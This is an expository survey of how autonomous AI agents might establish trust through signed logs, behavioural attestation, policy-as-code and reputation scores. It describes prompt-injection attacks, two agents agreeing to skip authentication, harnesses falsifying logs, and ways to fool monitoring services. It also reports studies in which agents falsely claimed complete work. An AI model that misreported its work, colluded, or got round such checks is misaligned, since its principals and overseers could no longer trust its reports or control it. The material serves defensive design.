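# Behavioural attestation and policy-as-code as trust mechanisms among autonomous agents

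## Why an agent needs grounds for trusting another agent

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with tools attached, that takes actions for someone with little or no step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When the agents of two principals deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty and must decide how far to rely on software that others configured and run. One proposed answer combines behavioural attestation, which supplies signed evidence of what an agent has done, with policy-as-code, which supplies rules that a program can evaluate for what an agent with such evidence may do next.

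The protocols that let agents interact are recent. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents find and message one another. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) also lists payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. Agents still seem to interact little with agents they don't know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, carried out for the Australian government. It reports that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connect agents on purpose, even internally, and give their public-facing agents very little freedom to act.

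Suppose agent A buys supplies for a company, and agent B, which an unknown supplier runs, contacts it. B asks to read the company's order file and to be paid up to $500 for goods it will then deliver. The file lists quantities, delivery addresses and the prices that other suppliers charge. B may be honest and competent. It may also pass the prices to a competitor, take the money and send nothing, or do honest work badly. A human buyer would look the firm up, ask around and start with a small order, and A needs some equivalent way to decide whether to trust B.

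How much basis A has for trusting B depends on where the two agents meet. If one company ran both, trust would rest on provenance in Reid and colleagues' account, because the company knows where each agent came from. In a marketplace with common rules, trust would rest on that shared framework. But A meets B on the open internet, where agents distrust unknown counterparties by default, so A either verifies B or has no grounds for trusting it.

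### What a key and a credential establish

B signs its request. To make a digital signature, B uses a private key that only B should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The signing program usually works on a hash of the message, a short fixed-length value that changes if a single character of the message changes. NIST's *digital signature*, a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what a proper implementation provides: evidence of origin, evidence that nobody altered the data, and non-repudiation, which NIST defines as a third party's ability to verify that the data came from a specific entity in possession of the private key. However, if a thief has copied B's key, requests signed by the thief will also pass the check. Even if only B holds the key, A learns who signed the request but nothing about the signer's competence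 or plans.

A verifiable credential adds a third party's claim about an agent. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes how an issuer signs the claim, the holder stores it and shows it on demand, and a verifier checks the signature and decides whether to trust the issuer. The supplier could issue B a credential stating that B may sell on its behalf. The format is reasonably mature. According to the World Wide Web Consortium's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), all but two of the documents in the family were web standards by May 2025. A and B do not need a common identity provider. In the design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), each agent presents its credential, and one agent's provider confirms the other's credential with the provider that vouches for it.

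So A can learn who signed the request and who authorised the signer, but not how B will behave. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Even a true claim of authority establishes only what B is allowed to do. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced, a signed mandate records what a user has approved, such as a spending cap. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that the mandate attests authorisation but does not show whether the agent reasoned correctly before making the purchase.

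*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that an agent's identity credential may refer to: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, or the authority that a principal has delegated. An attacker can subvert the instructions or steal the credentials without touching the model. B could also hold valid credentials for all four and still leak the order file.

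### Three meanings of attestation

An attestation is a signed statement about an agent that a counterparty can check for origin and integrity. The literature confusingly uses the word for statements about different things. An attestation of identity names B's owner or operator, as the supplier's credential does. In an attestation of software, a processor signs a measurement of the program in a protected area, so that A can check that B runs the code its operator published. An attestation of behaviour describes what B has done, for instance that during its last forty orders it opened only the files it had permission to open.

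Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, regard behavioural attestation as an open problem because verified software built on a language model can still take actions that nobody specified when the processor measured it. AEGIS, proposed in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) for agents on high-performance computing clusters, derives constraints from the job an agent is authorised to do and attests whether its observed actions satisfied them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes combining behavioural and hardware attestation. Each entry in the agent's signed action record (the action, the authorising principal, the tool calls, the outcome) would refer to a fresh hardware check. A reviewer could then check whether the agent had permission and whether the machine was in a known state at the time.

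### From evidence to permission

Evidence only helps if something acts on it. With policy-as-code, A's company writes its rules in a formal language and a program applies them. A rule might permit a payment if it is at most $500, the counterparty's credential is valid today, and the counterparty's trust score, computed from its behavioural record and other evidence, exceeds 0.95. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, favours this form because organisations can audit the rules, version them and verify them mathematically before deployment.

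A more basic reason to keep the rules out of the agent's prompt is that the agent may not follow them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a prototype in which agents from two separate domains authenticated each other, following plain-language instructions in their prompts. In one run, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka, both agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their stated policy. The experimenters attributed this to the language model treating the policy as negotiable. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but if a program outside the model evaluates the rule, the agents can't negotiate over it.

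The score in such a rule makes it easy to confuse reputation with trust. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability and "trust" for the private threshold that one party sets in one context. They also define trust as a degree of belief, which is closer to ordinary usage; the threshold is how much belief a given task demands. Suppose B has completed 400 orders, 392 of them successfully, for a success rate of 98%. Everyone sees the same history, but A's company might require 95% for a $500 payment and 99.5% for access to the order file, so B would receive the payment but not the access. Another buyer might refuse both. The stricter threshold for the file makes sense because a bank can often reverse a payment, but the disclosure of a price list to a competitor can't be undone.

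### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong sort the possible grounds for relying on another agent into six. Applied to B, they look like this:

- Brief: A relies on credentials that third parties have signed, which are only as good as their issuers and can outlive the good behaviour they describe.
- Claim: B publishes a profile of its own identity and skills, such as the AgentCard in A2A, and nobody has verified it.
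- Proof: B supplies cryptographic evidence of what it ran or did, from plain signatures to zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else), but a correct proof can accompany a harmful action.
- Stake: B deposits money that it loses if it misbehaves, which works only when someone detects the misbehaviour and the deposit exceeds what B could gain by cheating.
- Reputation: A consults the ratings that earlier counterparties left, a signal that lags behind conduct and that fake identities and colluding raters can distort.
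- Constraint: A's company restricts what B can reach, whatever B intends, at the price of making B less useful, and the restriction can itself have holes.

They conclude that none of the six suffices alone. They recommend requiring proof and stake before high-impact actions, using credentials for identity and discovery, and letting reputation influence ranking and rate limits but never be a reason to waive a core safeguard. They compared protocol designs and known attacks but did not test any combination, so their recommendation is less well supported than their conclusion that no single ground suffices. That conclusion is hard to dispute, and existing protocols already mix grounds: A2A relies on claims and constraints, AP2 on credentials, proofs and constraints, and ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, adds reputation and stake.

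Hu and Rong also grade interactions into four tiers by potential harm. Small reversible payments, probably including B's $500, fall in the second-lowest tier, which requires a signed statement of intent, a narrow permission, a durable receipt and a small refundable bond. Read-only access falls in the lowest tier, where an agent's own claims and any available credentials are enough. Hu and Rong limit that tier to tasks of negligible impact, which should exclude a confidential order file. But a policy author who wrote the rule around the words "read-only" would allow B's request for the file, the riskier of its two requests.

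### What language models add to the problem

Much of this would apply to any online service with an unknown owner. Language models make the problem harder, partly because they receive both instructions and data as text. Anyone who can put text in front of B can try to give it orders, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose B opens a courier's web page to check delivery times, and someone has planted a line there telling agents to forward any price list they hold. If B complies, it does so with a genuine key, a valid credential and a clean record. Tomašev and colleagues connect this with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority it properly holds. Hu and Rong note that models tend to adapt to what the other side appears to want, so an adversary may also be able to shift a well-rated agent's conduct gradually over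 the course of a conversation.

Agents also misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on file-review jobs small enough to fit in each model's working memory, and compared their final reports with logs of what they had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent did not read every file, even when reading one line of a file counted as reading it. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. A language model classified the reports as honest or misleading, and the agents were reporting to their own users,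 so the percentages may not carry over to a sales conversation between A and B, though there is little reason to expect agents to be more candid with a stranger.

Other studies also find that agents misreport their work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that signal completion explicitly. Language models acting as judges detected it there barely better than chance, with a best score of 0.54 on a measure where chance is 0.5. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues misreports by coding agents, 69.3% of which overstate task success. One agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a branch that the pull request did not track.

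The operator can also misdescribe the agent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) considers a service that advertises one model but runs another, where the customer cannot inspect the weights or the routing. The proposed check compares the agent's behaviour with samples from the advertised model. A mismatch is behavioural evidence against the operator's claim, but it does not attest to what the remote machine runs.

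The same model can also produce different outputs from the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, and Reid and colleagues add that small changes in wording can alter the result. For a conventional order-processing service, a good test of the current version is a good guide to how it will handle the next request. But B's 400 orders give an estimated success rate, which holds only while the supplier leaves the model and its instructions unchanged.

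If A's company can't tell what B will do from B's documents or its description of itself, it can monitor B's behaviour and adjust B's permissions accordingly. Some component records each of B's actions and its outcome, and a program condenses the records into a score. When B makes a request, a decision point (the program that evaluates requests against the policy) applies the rule for that task to the score, and an enforcement point allows or blocks the action. Whatever happens next is also recorded and feeds into the score. Tomašev and colleagues outline most of this process. In their outline, monitoring feeds into an agent's reputation, reputation widens or narrows its permissions, and a sudden fall in the score cancels permissions already granted. Errors in the record affect every later step, and evidence from Smyth and colleagues suggests that B's own account of its work is a poor basis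 for that record.

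## Recording what an agent did

A behavioural record is a list of entries, usually one for each action. If B reads A's order file, the entry should give the request, the action B took, the outcome, the time and the version of the policy that applied. The version matters because A's company may later tighten its rules, and a read that was allowed in March shouldn't count against B in May. The entry also needs the details that determine what the action did, such as an email's recipient. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires logs to include the requested action but not arguments of this kind. If the log records only that B sent an email, a reader can't tell whether the price list went to a courier or to a competitor.

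*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source governance software ("Know Your Agents") that stores seven kinds of entry: prompts, responses, tool calls with their arguments, tool results, messages that delegate work, human approvals and system messages. The software also hashes 18 configuration fields, including the model, tools and system prompt, because a one-line edit to the prompt can change what an agent does without appearing in the log of its actions.

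Whoever writes an entry normally signs it. Two parties to a deal can also sign a shared receipt. If A signs that the goods arrived and B signs that it received $500, neither can later rewrite the other's half. (Two colluding parties can of course sign a receipt for an order that never took place.)

### Hash chains and what they miss

Signatures protect entries one at a time, so someone who controls the log can still drop a signed entry. A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it:

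h_i = H(h_{i-1}, entry_i)

Here H is a hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of B's visit has three entries:

1. 10:00, B reads the delivery addresses.
2. 10:01, B opens the price list.
3. 10:02, B confirms the order.

The logger computes h_1 from h_0 and the first entry, h_2 from h_1 and the second, and h_3 from h_2 and the third. A keeps a copy of h_3. If the supplier later changes the second entry to "B reads the product codes", recomputing the chain gives a different h_2 and therefore a different h_3, which doesn't match A's copy. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect.

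But suppose that at 10:01 B also emailed the price list to a competitor, and nothing logged the email. The chain still has three entries, h_3 is the value A expects, and every check passes.

Without A's copy of h_3, the supplier could change the second entry undetected by recomputing everything after it. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a chained log, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so its verifier can check the log against a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, each row also carries a sequence number, so the verifier can report whether it found a gap or an altered row. The system can erase old contents, such as customers' addresses, without breaking the chain, because the row hashes cover digests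 of the contents.

KYA uses a keyed hash, which nobody can recompute without a secret key. In Quadri's example, a bank's agents process a loan application and produce a chain of 20 to 30 entries. If someone alters the result of the sanctions check, verification fails at the next entry. The keyed hash stops an intruder who can edit the database but doesn't have the key. The operator has the key and could still forge a chain, as could an outsider who receives the key to check one. Quadri leaves verification by several parties to future work. KYA also keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent so that many runs can write at once. As a result, if someone deleted a whole run, the remaining chains would not reveal it.

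### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the end of a hash chain, A would need every later entry, including B's dealings with other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, B supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash for each level, and A recomputes the path up to the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a tree with 20 levels has room for 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, and a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

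The proof shows only that the entry is in the tree. If B proves 392 successful orders and omits the eight failures, all 392 proofs are still correct, so A also needs to know how many entries the tree contains to detect the omission.

A needs to get the root from a source that B's supplier can't secretly change, and the supplier must not be able to show different roots to different customers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives Certificate Transparency as a model. Certificate Transparency is a public, append-only Merkle log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An append-only log kept in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but everyone else still has to trust the operator.

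### Why a second record is needed

Zhao proves that signing a log cannot reveal an email left out of it. In Zhao's model, the audited party writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. If B sends two approved emails in March and logs both, its log is identical to the one it would produce if it also sent a third email without approval and didn't log it. The signatures and hashes match too, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "every email had approval" would be wrong in the second. Proving a violation is easier because it takes only one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it.

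In a teaching case Zhao constructed, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classes that email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness, the program that runs a model, calls its tools and writes the log. They then made the harness falsify its log as it wrote, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. Logs can also be wrong even when nobody falsifies them. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran unmodified, rejected some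 of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Among 16 agent frameworks, they found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and mixed them with the originals. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

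A second record that the harness didn't write did help. It held all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. A program compared it with the harness's log in both directions. On 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on the 84 clean records. On an earlier set of runs, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions named beforehand. The researchers reduced the 37 to one only with exemptions they partly wrote after seeing the records.

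The second record has to cover effects as well as messages. When the harness reported a failing test to the model as passed, the log of model traffic recorded the false result. Only the test process's exit code exposed it, in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The runs were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it's unclear how well the method would work for an agent making purchases over several weeks, but the result fits Zhao's proof closely enough that the need to record effects seems secure.

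### Choosing a witness

The candidates for keeping the second record of B's behaviour differ in what they can see and what they could gain by lying.

| Witness | What it can see | What it could gain by lying |
|---|---|---|
| B or its operator | Potentially everything B does, including steps that never leave its machine | A better record, and so more orders |
| The counterparty | Its own dealings with B, including whether the goods arrived | A refund, or harm to a competitor |
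| A gateway that carries B's traffic | Whatever passes through it, though sometimes only in encrypted form | Little, unless B's operator runs it or pays for it |
| An independent measuring service | The samples of behaviour it receives | Fees from agents that want good marks |

The gateway looks like the best of the four, but a lot depends on who runs it. Zhao treats the mail gateway as independent because a different team in the same firm operates it. That may be enough for an internal audit, but A would still be taking the supplier's word. Dai and colleagues likewise assume an honest operator for their second record. They partly avoid relying on that assumption by comparing the record with the model provider's own copies of the calls. All 708 copies they retrieved matched byte for byte. A would presumably need the supplier's cooperation to see such copies, and they wouldn't show whether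 the goods arrived. A has to rely on earlier customers for that.

A gateway can also reveal missing log entries. *HANSARD* (2026) places witnesses at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each witness numbers its entries separately for each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The witnesses cannot detect activity on channels they do not cover.

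Pelto (2026) proposes an independent measuring service in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*. NBTP is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. The "Standards Track" label on its first page gives only its intended status, and the April 2026 version carried an expiry date of 6 October 2026. An agent sends a sample of its text to an "oracle scanner", which the agent's operators may not run. The scanner scores the sample from 0 to 1 on coherence drift, hallucination density and alignment friction, and signs the result. The agent then countersigns and broadcasts it. Agents may also report on themselves, but these reports have a base weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for a scanner's, and don't count towards the network's overall assessment of an agent.

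Under NBTP, an agent must broadcast a signed signal that it is still active at least every 120 seconds, and after 300 seconds without one its counterparties downgrade it to "suspect". NBTP thus treats silence as evidence against the agent, whereas for Zhao a missing record leaves the verdict open and does not prove a violation. Pelto's rule penalises agents that go silent to hide, but also honest agents whose connection fails. The draft softens this by letting an agent recover as soon as its signal returns.

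The bigger weakness is that the agent supplies the text, so B could send the scanner its polite order confirmations and never the message that leaked the prices. To deter agents from submitting trivial text to keep their scores fresh, Pelto requires a small computation for each scan and a minimum variety of characters, but neither requirement forces B to submit the incriminating message. The draft also does not specify how to compute the three measures, and it reports no trial. Pelto acknowledges that NBTP measures deviation from an agent's own past, so an agent that has always leaked prices would look normal. If nobody has validated the baseline, the draft forbids revoking an agent on the basis of the output alone.

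### A test on shared supercomputers

AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, monitors an agent from the operating system of the machine the agent runs on, so the agent can't choose what to show. It is designed to counter prompt injection against an agent with valid credentials, for example through instructions hidden in a data file on a supercomputer that many research groups share.

Before the agent starts, someone declares a profile of what it may do in five areas: which files it may read or write and how much, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much time and memory it may use, and whether data may cross between projects or agents. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute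 a looser one.

A monitor on each machine then intercepts six kinds of request to the operating system, covering file access, network connections and the start of new programs. Every second, it sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and grades any violation. The verifier also raises an alert for a possible hidden channel if one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation, removes its access to shared files for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes the credentials for a critical one.

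The researchers ran four attacks three times each on one 256-core machine: instructions hidden in shared files, instructions that another user's job left in a temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all 12. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, mostly because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting window. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. Before detection, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is very little compared with a genomics dataset, but 519 bytes is enough to hold a short price list.

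The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. The monitor itself added more overhead. In stress tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer, an upper bound that ordinary jobs shouldn't approach. In simulations, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500.

Other simulated runs compared AEGIS with existing defences. Data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and behaviour analytics for single agents caught none. AEGIS caught three by default and all four with its optional library of known injection patterns switched on. Switching off any one of its specialised checks let exactly one attack through, and a policy that only listed permitted file paths caught nothing. Because the checks match the attacks so closely, it's hard to predict how AEGIS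 would handle an attack nobody had built a check for. It raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but the sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be around 7%.

*Attestation is All You Need* acknowledges the profile as the main limitation, because an action that the profile permits by mistake does not count as a violation. AEGIS also reacts only after a forbidden action has begun, and it depends on a trustworthy operating system, monitor and job scheduler. It suits a computing centre that wants to police agents on its own machines, but it is less useful to A, whose company has no monitor on the supplier's servers and would have to trust whoever does.

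### Declaring a policy to strangers

An agent could also publish its declared limits, so that counterparties can compare them with its record. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes this in a protocol named TrustTrack. Before joining a task, each agent discloses a signed, machine-readable policy stating its constraints, such as which data it may use, which jurisdiction's rules it follows and how many requests it may make. A hash of the policy goes on a blockchain, so the operator can't swap in a more convenient version after a dispute. Each log entry then contains the agent's identifier, the hash of the policy, the action and its parameters, the time and context, optional references to other agents in the workflow, and the agent's signature. The agent can batch the entries in a Merkle tree and publish only the root.

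For A, this would be better than an unsigned promise, because B could not later deny declaring that it would keep prices confidential. However, B writes and signs the log itself, so the unlogged email remains a problem. Li describes the work as a "vision proposal and protocol blueprint" and reports no implementation or test. Its examples from drug development, law, city infrastructure and software are illustrations.

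### What a perfect log would still lack

Suppose a witness that A trusts has correctly recorded all of B's actions. The log shows that B opened the price list, but it may not show why. B may have needed it to fill in the order, misread its instructions, or obeyed a line that someone planted on a web page. If the log includes prompts, an auditor may find the planted line, but the same action can still fit several explanations. Similarly, Zhao notes that a logged human confirmation doesn't show what the person understood or intended.

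Some conduct also falls outside any log of the agent's actions. For example, an employee of the supplier could copy A's prices from B's memory into a spreadsheet without B taking any action. Even a gateway that inspects every message may not detect a price list that B has paraphrased or split across several harmless-looking emails.

Finally, people have to agree on what counts as a violation. A program can check whether an approval names the right recipient. A rule such as "discloses no identifying information" is much harder to check, and Zhao lists it among the things that records alone can't settle. The IETF draft that Zhao examined leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each organisation, and NBTP doesn't define good or bad behaviour. So A's company might treat passing a delivery address to a courier as a leak, while the supplier treats it as part of the job. And if the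 company counts late deliveries as failures and the supplier doesn't, they will calculate different success rates for B from the same 400 entries.

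## Turning records into a trust score

A rule such as "pay if the score exceeds 0.95" needs a number, but B's record is a list of 400 entries. B's success rate of 0.98 would work, but an agent that has completed a single order would then score 1.0. Scoring rules differ mainly in how they treat short records, old evidence and raters whose honesty nobody has checked.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

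Jøsang and Ismail proposed the Beta reputation system in 2002. Suppose B has a fixed but unknown probability x of handling an order properly. Before any evidence arrives, the rule treats every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

x^r (1 − x)^s

This is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is the score:

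(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent whose only outcome was good scores 2/3, or 0.67, and an agent with 98 good outcomes out of 100 scores 99/102, or 0.97. B, with 392 out of 400, scores 393/402, or 0.98, so the correction hardly changes the score when the record is long.

The mean alone still doesn't show how much evidence it rests on, since one success in two interactions and 100 in 200 both give 0.5. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) keeps the success rate and adds a second number, certainty. This measures how far the distribution has moved from its initial flat line, calculated as half the area between the two curves. Certainty is about 0.19 for one success in two and 0.82 for 100 in 200. It rises with more evidence and falls when good and bad outcomes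 conflict. An agent with one success in one interaction would have a rate of 1.0 but a certainty of only 0.25, so a rule that set a minimum for both would exclude it.

A's company could get a similar effect by comparing the threshold with the lower end of the range of plausible success rates (a 95% interval), so that a newcomer can't pass by luck. After a single success, an agent's range is 16% to 99%. After B's 392 successes out of 400, it is about 96% to 99%.

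All of this assumes that x stays the same. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's trustworthiness doesn't depend on its incentives or on whom it is dealing with. That is doubtful for B. The supplier could replace B's model overnight, and an agent that behaves well only until a large enough order arrives breaks the assumption completely.

### How fast to forget

If agents change, recent outcomes should count for more. One method multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new outcome. With λ = 0.9, an outcome from ten orders ago carries about 35% of the weight of the latest one. The total weight of the evidence can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which limits the score, so whoever sets a threshold needs to know λ. With λ = 0.9, the total weight is at most 10 and the highest possible Beta score is 11/12, or 0.92, so B could not reach the 0.95 threshold for payments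 even with a flawless record. Raising λ to 0.99 raises the maximum score to 0.99, which is still short of the 99.5% that A's company requires for the order file.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, forget by the clock. Their system, Cairn, collects ratings from 0 to 1 that agents submit after using a tool, a data source or another agent. The weight of a rating halves every three days. Cairn computes the Beta mean μ from the remaining weight n and pulls it towards 0.5 when n is small:

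c = n / (n + 3)

score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

Here c is the confidence, which Cairn reports alongside the score. If a new agent's only rating is a 0, then μ is 0.33, c is 0.25 and the score is 0.458, so one hostile rater can't lower the score much.

A half-life of three days may suit web services that change constantly, but it is harsh on an agent that trades at B's pace. If B received one perfect rating every day, its score would hover between 0.68 and 0.72 indefinitely. To stay above 0.95, it would need about eleven perfect ratings a day. Bad evidence fades just as quickly. Twenty ratings of 0 would push B's score down to about 0.10, but after 15 days without new ratings it would be back at 0.48 with a confidence of 0.17, close to the values for an agent nobody has rated. Cairn keeps the old ratings, so A could look them up, but a rule based only on the score and the confidence would miss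 them.

A simpler rule needs no counts at all. The exponential average updates the old score T with the latest outcome x, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

T_new = ρT_old + (1 − ρ)x

The factor ρ sets how much of the old score survives each update. For an agent that starts at 0.95, the choice of ρ has these effects:

| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one failure | 0.855 | 0.9405 |
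| Clean interactions needed to return to 0.95 | 11 | 18 |
| Failures in a row before the score falls below 0.5 | 7 | 64 |

B fails about one order in 50. With ρ = 0.9, a failure would take it from 0.98 to 0.88 and block its payments for the next nine orders, although its performance hasn't changed. With ρ = 0.99, B would fall below 0.95 only after four failures in a row. But if the supplier installed a broken model, B could botch dozens of orders before its score looked alarming. No single value of ρ lets the score respond quickly to real changes without overreacting to bad luck. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight of the past according to how changeable the agent has been, rather than setting a fixed factor by hand. They report good results in simulations and on Amazon Marketplace data. A's company could also keep a fast and a slow average, with a lower threshold for the fast one.

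*Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the exponential average as the upper level of a two-level score. Agents submit "skillsets", such as trained models or sets of scripts, to a registry on a shared ledger, and a verifier built on a language model tests each one. For a trained model, the skillset's score is exp(−γΔ), where Δ is the gap between claimed and measured performance and γ sets how severely that gap is penalised. If an agent claims 95% accuracy and the verifier measures 90%, a γ of 10 would give 0.61. For scripts, the score is an average over the declared features, based on whether the verifier finds each one in the code. The skillset's score then becomes the x in the agent's exponential average. The registry rejects skillsets that score below one threshold. If an agent's score falls below another, the registry can blacklist its key or take its stake.

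Gao and colleagues give no value for ρ, and they tested the verifier but not the score. On a hardware prototype, the verifier classified all 50 test models correctly, including ten that the researchers had falsified. On 171 published skills made of scripts, its results matched human labels for 83.91% of 1,478 features. It did worst on descriptions of how a skill behaves, which is what A wants to know about. Its F1 score there (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) was only 0.498. The score also depends on what an agent submits, so B could leak the price list with honestly described scripts and keep its score. B could also raise its average by submitting trivial skillsets. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem with tasks, where an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

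### Whose ratings count

Agent A has never dealt with agent B, so it depends on other agents' ratings of B. Averaging them is risky because a single extreme rating can shift the mean. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the on-chain summary in ERC-8004 returns a plain mean. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each rating by the rater's own standing. Since that standing also depends on ratings, EigenTrust repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

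Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. Take a network of three agents:

| Rater | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | – |

All three agents start with a standing of 1/3. In each round, every rater's standing is multiplied by the share it gives an agent, and the sum of these amounts is that agent's new standing. After the first round, A has 0.5, B has 0.267 and C has 0.233. A's ratings now carry more weight, so B rises to 0.4 in the second round. The values settle at 0.417 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.25 for C. B ends well above its first-round value because its good rating comes from A, which has the highest standing.

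Now suppose B and C give all their trust to each other. Nobody rates A, so A drops to zero after one round and the pair holds all the standing in the network, whether or not it deserves any. EigenTrust counters this with pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network, which receive a fixed share a of the standing in every round:

new standing of j = (1 − a) × Σ (share from i to j × standing of i) + a × p_j

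Here p_j is agent j's portion of the share reserved for pre-trusted peers. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, A keeps a score of 0.2, but B and C together still hold 0.8 because A rated them well. If A withdraws those ratings, their combined score shrinks by 20% a round towards zero. So pre-trusted peers protect the network only while none of them vouches for a member of the clique. Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted peers, which is awkward on an open network where the agents share no authority.

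EigenTrust also fits badly with a rule like A's because its standings add up to 1, so they only measure agents relative to each other. In a network of a million agents, the average standing is one millionth, and a threshold of 0.95 is meaningless. Even the top-ranked agent may be a cheat if the rest of the network cheats too.

In Wang and colleagues' method, A forms its own view of B. Trust is split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and A multiplies the belief and disbelief in each report by its belief in the referrer who sent it. If A's belief in C as a referrer is 0.6, and C reports a belief of 0.9 and a disbelief of 0.05 in B, A gets a belief of 0.54, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.43. A negative report from an unreliable referrer leaves A mostly uncertain about B. After dealing with B, A compares the outcome with C's report and adjusts its trust in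 C, which falls more if a wrong report was confident than if it was tentative.

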